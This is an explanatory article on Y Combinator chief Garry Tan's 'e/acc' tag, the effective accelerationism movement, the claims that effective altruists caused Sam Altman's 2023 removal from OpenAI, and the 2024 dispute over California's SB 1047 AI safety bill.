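# Garry Tan, effective accelerationism and the dispute with AI-safety advocates, 2023–2024

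## Who is Garry Tan, and what did "e/acc" on his profile mean?

Garry Tan is a Canadian-American investor and, since January 2023, the chief executive of Y Combinator, the best-known of the Silicon Valley firms that fund and train new startups. In 2023 he added "e/acc" to his profile on X, formerly Twitter. It is short for effective accelerationism, an online movement begun in 2022 whose supporters want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Tan also publicly opposed two overlapping groups: effective altruists, who try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and supporters of laws meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. The wider dispute extended to Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI in November 2023 and the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models.

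Tan studied computer engineering at Stanford and was an early designer and engineering manager at Palantir, the data-analysis company. In 2008 he took his blogging startup, Posterous, which Twitter later bought, through Y Combinator. According to *Garry Tan*, Y Combinator's page about its chief executive, he first worked at the firm as a partner from 2011 to 2015. He also co-founded Initialized Capital, an early-stage venture fund.

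Y Combinator takes a small stake in each startup it admits, coaches the founders for about three months and then presents them to investors at an event called Demo Day. Airbnb, Instacart and Reddit all started there, according to Fortune's *Garry Tan*. The firm funds hundreds of companies a year, which apply through its website, according to Stanford's introduction to Tan's 2023 talk, *Unconventional Advice for Founders*. Tan, its head, therefore has an audience of applicants, funded founders and investors that few other investors can match, so a slogan on his profile was likely to spread. Gazetteer SF's 2026 profile, *Into the Garryverse*, likens his standing among young founders to that of a big brother. He also spends money on San Francisco politics and posts about it a great deal, and in 2022 he helped fund the recall of a district attorney.

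### The movement behind the tag

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night talks on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. A handful of pseudonymous users, many of them engineers frustrated with their jobs at large technology companies, began meeting there early in the pandemic. One of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay published in The New Atlantis in early 2024. His main partner used the name "bayeslord". The Free Press put the audience for these talks at fewer than ten people at first and up to 10,000 in December 2023. That same month, Emily Baker-White's *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* in Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google.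 Verdon had since co-founded Extropic, a startup designing a new kind of chip for AI, which has raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the fullest early statement of the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points posted that July. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. The founders treat life as a product of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources towards the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation. They equate speeding up the whole process with following the "will of the universe". Verdon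 adds, speaking only for himself and part of the movement, that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars.

The founders oppose regulation partly because they think regulators know too little. They argue that a regulator works from a crude model of a system too chaotic and too poorly observed for anyone to steer, and that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. The rest of their argument comes from biology, in particular R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which ties the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation in a population. In the simplest version, type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at a fixed rate fᵢ, while the average rate is f̄. Each share then changes at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), so the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of f, and without variation it doesn't rise at all. The founders argue that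 heavy regulation narrows the range of things people try and so slows civilisation down. When a new technology appears, they would let people discover its uses through the market.

The argument has gaps at nearly every step. The founders cite the Crooks theorem for their physics, but it compares the odds of a process with the odds of the same process run backwards, which alone does not rank two different futures. Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, that would not give anyone a duty to help. A commenter on the post made this point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish younger living things. Fisher's result assumes a population that survives its failed experiments, as other startups do when one closes, but people who fear extinction from AI have in mind a failure with no survivors.

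Much of the disagreement is about how likely such a failure is. Verdon gives it a "zero or near zero probability", as quoted by Émile Torres in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. This also explains how both founders can repeatedly say they support alignment, the work of making AI serve human welfare. Bayeslord called alignment valuable "reliability engineering", The New Atlantis reports. To someone who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible, safety means making a product that works, and it gives no reason to slow down.

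Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger public with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023. He praised markets and technology for together creating abundance, predicted an "intelligence takeoff", and named Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". His list of enemies included "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview". A critic in Fortune (2023) thought the last of these would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley for long. In the harshest passage, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

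Sifted, a news site for European startups, traced the e/acc subculture to Andreessen's manifesto, but the movement was already seventeen months old when he published it. Tan already had the tag on his profile by then, so he cannot have added it to show support for the manifesto.

### Effective altruists, doomers and decels

The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out where money or effort will do the most good, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is one of several causes they fund. Accelerationists share the moral ambition but, as Mother Jones describes their view, consider speeding up profit-driven innovation a moral good in itself. The hostility goes back to the movement's founding. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that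 he and his friends "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it.

AI safety is older and broader than effective altruism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. For years, the people concerned with the subject were mostly rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear thinking, and later effective altruists as well. Concern spread beyond these groups after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". By the summer when Tan displayed his tag, someone who wanted rules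 for AI did not necessarily have any connection with effective altruism.

Accelerationists had two insults for such people. A "doomer" is someone who thinks that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe or human extinction. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone who supposedly wants slower technological progress. A person can be one without being the other, since many engineers fear that AI may cause a catastrophe and build it anyway. In practice, accelerationists used the two words in much the same way. The technology critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treats both as ways to dismiss anyone who points to risks. Accelerationists used "decels" for academics, ethicists, journalists and regulators with doubts about AI, according to Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024).

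Tan also used "decel" outside AI policy. In May 2024 he attacked Jeffrey Tumlin, the head of San Francisco's transport agency, over self-driving cars. "Decels want to prevent technology from ever existing", he wrote, and he called for Tumlin's dismissal. But Tumlin had asked the operators for more detailed data and wanted state rules based on how well the cars performed. He had also acknowledged that they could become safer than human drivers, according to Gazetteer SF's *Garry Tan’s mudslinging against SFMTA Chief Tumlin is a bizarre battle*.

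### When Tan had the tag, and what he said about it

Nobody seems to have recorded when Tan added "e/acc" to his profile. He had done so by 28 July 2023, when Hasan Chowdhury of Business Insider wrote about the technology leaders who were adding it to theirs. The Irish Times mentioned it on 7 September, in an article that wrongly called Tan a co-founder of Y Combinator. By 5 October the hostile podcast Sad Francisco (2023) was calling him the "self-appointed voice" of the movement, though there is no sign that he claimed that role. On 30 December Fortune (2023) named him, with Andreessen, among the Silicon Valley figures who add the label to their profiles.

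It is unclear whether Tan put "e/acc" in his display name or in the short biography below it. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés referred to the "bios and display names" of Andreessen and Tan together, without saying who used which, and most other journalists mentioned only Tan's "profile".

It is equally unclear when Tan removed the tag. Gazetteer SF found it still in place around May or June 2024, but it is missing from a 2026 copy of his profile at SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Garry Tan's profile on X*. Tan has given no known explanation. The removal may not reflect a change of heart, because he edits his profile casually. When a local newspaper nicknamed him "the Dork Knight", he liked the name enough to make it his X handle for a while.

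There is no known statement in which Tan defines e/acc. The closest is a post from July 2023, around the time the tag first drew notice. He wrote that AI is powerful, that power corrupts, and that "Too much AI power in the hands of the few is too dangerous". His proposed remedy was "Open source and accelerationism". By open source he presumably meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

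In this post, Tan argues about who should hold power and doesn't mention thermodynamics. He shares the e/acc founders' distrust of central control, but he also accepts that AI can be dangerous, and he sees the danger as a few people owning the technology. Many safety advocates would agree that this is a danger. They would add that a sufficiently capable system might do harm no matter who owned it, and that distributing copies could then make things worse.

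His other known remark from that summer is about loyalty more than ideas. In August, he told Beff Jezos, "We in the fight together now". The relationship was also financial. The Free Press reported in December 2023 that Tan was an investor in Verdon's startup. Business Insider wrote that many of the movement's supporters were investors, founders and engineers who stood to profit from faster technology. These financial interests don't prove that Tan's opinion was insincere, but a reader who saw only "e/acc" on his profile would not have known about his investment.

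The safest reading of the tag is that it publicly declared allegiance. Asparouhova calls it a sign of solidarity. Santiago Cortés separates the e/acc label from the ideas behind it, counts at least seven offshoots with their own labels, and quotes the design scholar Ruby Justice Thelot on the appeal of a label that signals that its users are doing good and "have a common enemy". Among Tan's allies, the term could also refer to things that had little to do with AI. Chris Prucha, an accelerationist and co-founder of the software company Notion, told The Free Press that the "first physical manifestation" of e/acc was GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that Tan supported and that campaigns for more housing, better maths teaching and a well-funded police force.

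A person can want all of that, and also want open AI models, without believing that the universe has a will, that minds should move out of human bodies, or that the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero. Tan publicly aligned himself with people who did believe those things, but neither the tag nor his known posts about accelerationism establish that he believed them too.

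## Did effective altruists remove Sam Altman from OpenAI, as accelerationists said?

Four directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, and two of them had ties to effective altruism. Accelerationists concluded that effective altruists had staged a coup to slow AI down. Later evidence points mostly to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, although the directors' distrust extended to safety, among other subjects.

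The board could dismiss Altman because of how the founders had set up OpenAI. They started it in 2015 as a non-profit because they did not want a single for-profit company to control the superintelligence they hoped to build. In 2019, needing far more money than donors would give, they placed a for-profit company under the non-profit and left the non-profit's board in charge. The directors' job was to put safe development ahead of investors' returns, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explained during the crisis. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security.

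### The firing and the return

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid" with it (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*). The directors gave no examples of what he had hidden. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the weekend, and Brockman resigned in solidarity with Altman. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return failed, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, promptly hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit.

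By Monday afternoon, more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, signed it too and publicly expressed regret for his part. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the people who had appointed him gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article.

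By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. The new board included Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers, according to Gordon (2023) in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*. Shear had held the job for about 72 hours and said he was "deeply pleased" with the result, according to Taylor (2023) in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*. Altman's team had first demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, but D'Angelo kept his board seat and Altman did not regain his.

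Altman and Shear were both in the first group of founders, in 2005, at Y Combinator, the firm that Tan now runs. Altman had a location-sharing startup and Shear had an online calendar. Altman later served as the firm's president, and Shear became a part-time partner in 2011, according to Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster*. Tan's years as a partner there overlapped with both men's. The supposed plotters therefore replaced Altman with a startup insider, who had sold Twitch to Amazon in 2014 for nearly $1 billion.

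### Who made the accusation

The phrase that people remember came from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI", he wrote, then the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. Later retellings tend to omit the "if". Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted the post on 20 November and added that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

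Others were less careful. Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday afternoon and reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that they had used up their one shot. Beff Jezos replied in the thread that infiltration had always been the plan, and advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". The investor David Sacks instead wanted Altman reinstated, founders and investors with "skin in the game" on the board, and the non-profit turned into an ordinary company. Lichtenberg (2023) collected these posts on the Sunday in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, and noted that outsiders did not yet know exactly why the board had acted.

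Tan has no known posts from 17 to 22 November about the firing, whether blaming effective altruists or defending Altman. The Fortune articles that gathered investors' reactions quote Armstrong, Andreessen and Sacks, but not him. Tan posts so often that he may well have commented. But sharing a label with Andreessen and a former workplace with Altman does not show that he said effective altruists staged a coup.

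People who blamed effective altruists were sometimes vicious. Pirate Wires' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* called Toner the "decel queen of darkness" and emphasized a report that she had told an OpenAI executive the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that she made the remark after a company lawyer warned that the directors might breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. Her answer was a defensible reading of the non-profit's duties, since the board owed its loyalty to the mission and not to the share price, but it was a disastrous thing to say to employees who were about to lose their jobs.

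### What supports the charge

McCauley and Toner had both worked in the effective altruism movement, and Toner had been employed at Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat as part of the arrangement. So the movement had sought a say in how OpenAI was run years before anyone accused it of removing Altman.

People at OpenAI also disagreed about speed. In its first reports, Axios attributed the firing to a "culture clash" over the pace of development. At a staff meeting on the Saturday, Sutskever defended the decision as necessary to ensure that OpenAI built AI that "benefits all of humanity", and some employees took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPTs, custom chatbots meant as a first step towards AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. Platformer wrote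 that the release had reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

Relations between Altman and Toner had already soured over a paper she co-wrote in October. The paper praised Anthropic, a rival laboratory, for holding back its chatbot and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere. Altman told her she had harmed the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders were growing tired of press coverage that made them look like "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before the firing, they discussed this on an internal channel that included Sutskever, and one senior executive wrote that the company needed more "independence" from effective altruism.

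That exchange is good evidence that effective altruism had become a source of conflict inside OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of a coup by effective altruists, because the executives were the ones trying to change the balance by reducing the movement's influence. A director who learned of this might have feared for the board's independence without planning to slow down AI.

Some people who worried about AI risk accepted part of the accusation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long discussed the subject, commented in John Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" by lending Altman money and credibility before they had good reason to trust him, and then firing him without warning. On the movement's forum, a commenter in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* thought the effective altruists on the board had probably overreached by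 calling Altman dishonest without offering enough proof. Neither commenter had inside knowledge of the vote. Both were judging the board's behavior, on which the two camps largely agreed.

### Why the board acted

The vote count weakens the accusation. Firing Altman required four votes on a board of six, and only two directors, Toner and McCauley, had known ties to effective altruism. They also needed the votes of D'Angelo, a technology executive, and Sutskever, whom Roberts could not identify as part of the movement. An explanation of the firing has to account for those two votes as well.

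The official explanations focused on candour. On the Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision was due to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Early on Monday, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the directors' support for selling OpenAI's models.

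Both men had reasons to calm people down, and neither had taken part in the vote. Shear was repeating what the directors had told him, and he was soon threatening to quit because they would not back it up. His wording also doesn't rule out that the directors were uneasy about safety in general, as opposed to one product. But they had assured him, as their new chief executive, that OpenAI's commercial work could continue, which would be odd if they had wanted to halt it.

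More detail came out in December. Time reported that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board after her paper, and had falsely told one director that another wanted her gone at once. Its sources, people familiar with the discussions, said that this was typical of how he undermined the board but had not caused the firing by itself. The Washington Post reported that senior OpenAI managers' complaints to the directors about Altman's treatment of staff were a major factor in the firing. A person familiar with Altman's thinking conceded to The New Yorker that Altman had been "ham-fisted" about Toner but denied that he had manipulated anyone. Most of this came from anonymous people close to the board, who had an obvious interest in talking about honesty rather than effective altruism. The movement's reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange,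 FTX.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an outside review, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted because of a loss of trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the conclusions, in March 2024, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. The review did not support the theory of a safety coup, although that finding would have been convenient for a company that wanted to discredit its former directors.

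Toner gave her own account two months later in a podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She also accused Altman of concealing his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A board whose purpose was to oversee safety could not do its job if the chief executive misled it about safety, so the dispute about honesty was partly about safety. But this does not amount to a plot by a movement that wanted AI to slow down.

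The most useful testimony is Sutskever's sworn deposition from October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confirmed that before the firing he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came second-hand from Murati, which limits the memo's value as proof of what Altman did. But Sutskever wrote it before the public controversy began, and it records the reasons of a director whose vote the others needed.

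The deposition also gives some support to the accelerationists' account. Sutskever testified that, the day after the firing, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and several had links to effective altruism. The talks suggest that some directors would have welcomed a more cautious company once Altman was gone. But the talks came after the vote, and Sutskever said he had been unhappy with the idea.

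The charge of a coup by effective altruists is wrong about who decided and why, but two directors did come from a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously. This probably made them more willing to act on their distrust of Altman, even at the risk of wrecking a company worth up to $90 billion. The staff revolt does not settle the matter. The Free Press reported that almost all of the employees who threatened to quit were of the e/acc mindset, but Sutskever signed the same letter, and employees with shares had a financial reason to want the company to survive.

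### Replies to the accelerationists

Shear had criticised e/acc long before he was involved in the crisis. On 19 April 2023 he called it "the movement that rejects reality" and accused its members of doing whatever was most convenient and enriching for themselves, regardless of the consequences for everyone else. Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* drew attention to the post after his appointment. He wrote it more than three months before the first known mention of Tan's tag, and there is no sign that he had Tan in mind.

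Shear's other posts fit badly with the picture of doomers as enemies of progress. He called himself a doomer, but also "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build AI with human-level general ability. He once put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence at between 5 and 50 percent. He wanted to slow AI development from a speed of 10 to 1 or 2, with 0 being a pause. An accelerationist could fairly answer that this is still a very large slowdown in the technology that matters most to them. The disagreement is about the size of the risk, and someone who accepted even Shear's lower figure of 5 percent would have trouble defending full speed.

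Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended effective altruism at the end of November. He complained that critics talked as though the movement had done nothing but endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI affair. He pointed to its other work, including global health charities that he credited with saving about 200,000 lives, and to its large influence on AI. Many of his readers accepted his point about the charities but balked at the one about AI. One liked mosquito nets because anyone can check that they work, and asked why people who thought they could avert crises far in the future had not handled a boardroom coup better. Another concluded from the episode that the people "holding the purse strings" would make the decisions about AI, whatever theories the effective altruists had.

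Alexander persuasively answers the accelerationists' further claim that two directors' conduct discredits the whole effective altruist movement. Malaria charities are no less effective because OpenAI's board explained its decision badly. But his defence doesn't bear on why the board fired Altman.

Molly White and the writer Cory Doctorow rejected both camps. In her essay for Citation Needed, White argued that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume that immensely powerful AI will arrive soon. She said their argument over whether it will kill everyone or cure every disease distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, badly paid hidden labour and the erosion of artists' rights. She also warned against treating the OpenAI crisis as a two-sided debate, since most people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. In *The real AI fight*,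 published on 27 November, Doctorow (2023) described the two movements as being "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". He meant the belief that a program that predicts the next word would become superintelligent if its makers added enough data and computing power.

Doctorow's dismissal of the shared premise looks much weaker now than it did in 2023, because AI has advanced so quickly. White's complaint about distraction does not depend on that premise, since a biased hiring system does the same damage whether or not a superintelligence is coming. Nobody in the quarrel over Altman's job represented the people harmed by such systems.

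## What did Tan and Y Combinator say against SB 1047, and were they right?

Tan openly opposed SB 1047. In June 2024, Y Combinator sent California legislators a letter against the bill with signatures from more than 140 startup founders. The letter's most widely repeated claim, that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, was false. The founders had a better case about open-weight models, and legislators addressed several of their other complaints before the governor vetoed the bill in September.

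### The bill and its amendments

Scott Wiener, the state senator whose district includes Y Combinator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which early versions defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or with enough computing power to perform about as well. The amended text of 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the performance test and required that the computing power also cost more than $100 million. No existing model qualified. The most advanced had used roughly a tenth of the required computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

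Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes the model committed on its own; or comparably severe harm. The state's Attorney General could enforce these rules, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

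The Assembly committee rewrote much of the bill, and the new text appeared on 20 June, a day before the founders' letter became public. One change removed an exemption for developers who certified before training that a model would be harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Further amendments followed in July and August, some of them at the request of Anthropic. The California Legislature's final text differed from the June one in several ways that matter for judging the letter:

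| | Text of 20 June | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | The same |
| Adapted versions of covered models that count as new covered models | At least 3×10²⁵ further operations, at any cost | The same, but only above $10 million |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
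| Proof of compliance | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General |
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board | The board and an existing state agency |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

### Tan's posts and the founders' letter

In June Tan wrote on X that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect for AI in California", according to *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Government Technology. Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* reported that Y Combinator took its first public position on the bill with the letter of 21 June. Luther Lowe, the firm's head of public policy, called the letter grassroots and said it had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours. He said it represented "Little Tech", a name that Y Combinator and some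 venture investors use for startups as a political interest.

As chief executive, Tan shares responsibility for the letter, but journalists did not identify who wrote it or attribute any of its sentences to him. Wiener asked Y Combinator for advice in 2023, before he introduced the bill. By July 2024 he was still waiting for a detailed proposal.

Tan's next known remark was a reply to someone who had posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism. He wrote, "EA just doing EA things", as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. He was right about some of the supporters. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder. But another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, came from ordinary progressive politics. According to Astral Codex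 Ten, it contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The state council of the Service Employees International Union also supported the bill. The supporters' ties to effective altruism also have no bearing on whether developers should test dangerous models.

On 25 July, Wiener spoke at Y Combinator's San Francisco headquarters at the company's invitation. The event also included Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Tan sat in the front row but did not debate Wiener. A surprise speaker, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, compared the bill to making manufacturers of electric motors ensure that nobody used their motors illegally. "I would stop making electric motors," he said. Wiener told the audience he was open to dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill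 This AI Bill*, and the August amendments removed it. Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed with Wiener, because the bill would make it harder for founders to build new AI tools.

Other opponents wanted Congress, rather than California, to regulate AI. Tan may have agreed, but neither Goldman nor Government Technology quoted him on this. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener accepted that federal law would be better but said Congress had "a very poor record" of regulating technology.

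### Jail for developers

Y Combinator wrote that the penalty of perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The June text did require a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. But a false statement is perjury only if the person knows it is false. Wiener replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are incorrect predictions about a model. An officer would have committed no crime by missing a danger, but might have by knowing of one and swearing that there was none.

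NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, also opposed the penalty but described it in terms much closer to the bill's text, warning of possible imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities".

Wiener's letter also criticised Andreessen Horowitz, which made a better argument in its reply of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but noted that officers would have to swear to uncertain things, such as the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause. It argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. This is a fair objection to making people swear to forecasts, but it doesn't make the founders' claim true, and the August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

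The founders also wrote that no other product faced such a standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected a similar complaint in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who also opposed the bill. He pointed out that makers of drugs, aircraft and cars already have to evaluate their products against set safety standards. He was right that such duties are common, but the comparison is weaker on how to fulfil them, because the car industry has standard crash tests and AI developers had no agreed equivalent in 2024.

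### Vague duties

The founders feared that courts would stretch the bill to cover "pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. They were wrong, because no ordinary program needs 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Wiener answered that the bill didn't use the term "frontier model", which they had objected to. The term did appear in the name of the Frontier Model Division, but it didn't affect which models the bill covered.

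Their objection to the duties themselves was stronger. They called the bill's terms "fodder for judges to interpret however they like", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. A developer could reasonably wonder what counted as an "unreasonable risk" from a model more powerful than any in existence, or which "other grave harms" a court would think comparable to a nuclear attack. The August change to "reasonable care" helped, because courts routinely apply that standard in negligence cases, but it could not supply the missing tests.

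Critics also objected to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, arguing that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Wiener replied that he could understand this concern. The Assembly committee acknowledged that models of that size might turn out to be harmless and that smaller ones might become dangerous, so it let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027. This worried opponents such as Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, who told Goldman that "Rules can change overnight". But the $100 million minimum protected startups, and only the legislature could lower it.

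Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's $100 million minimum protected few startups, because many in AI had raised well over that amount. But a young company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model can also afford to test it.

Behind these complaints was Y Combinator's view that the people who misuse a model, not those who build it, should be held responsible for the harm. Wiener replied that injured people could already sue developers of any size under existing law, and that his bill added only a narrow power for the Attorney General. He understated this power when he wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the state could also act against an imminent threat to public safety. A criminal can use a motor, as in Ng's comparison, but a motor seldom gives anyone the means to kill thousands of people. The real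 disagreement was over how far a language model could provide those means, which the letter's argument about responsibility did not address.

### Loss of talent

The founders wrote that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". They reasoned that companies elsewhere would escape its burdens and gain a large advantage. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, so a company could not avoid the law by moving to Texas.

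The bill's text did not fully support either side. It defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model and did not exempt developers outside the state. But as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, it did not mention doing business in California, and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. A laboratory selling to Californians would probably have had to comply, but this was an open legal question that the founders presented as settled.

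The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill would drive people out of California. Wiener recalled similar warnings before the state passed its privacy law in 2018, after which the industry stayed. Andreessen Horowitz replied that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Neither example is good evidence of what SB 1047 would have done, because a privacy law is a different kind of burden and the job losses came before the bill existed.

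### Open-weight models

Y Combinator said the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". This claim was wrong when the founders made it, because the June text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies and adaptations they controlled. The final version added the same limit to the original model, to remove any remaining doubt. A requirement that covered copies downloaded by strangers would have stopped publication, because a developer cannot switch those copies off.

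They had a better argument against the bill's requirement that developers consider what other people might do to a model after its release, including removing its safeguards. The original developer remained responsible for adapted copies until someone added 3×10²⁵ operations of further training, nearly a third of the amount that brought a model under the bill. Yet OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Leaked figures for GPT-4 put its original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of further training.

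A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and withdraw access. The same duty was a heavier burden for companies that publish the weights, because they can do neither. Safety advocates could answer that publishing the weights really is riskier, and that a model anyone can cheaply turn into a weapon should stay unpublished. The August amendments reduced the burden by requiring reasonable care and excluding harms to which the model made no material contribution, but they did not remove it, and the founders' claim that the bill would discourage publication remained arguable.

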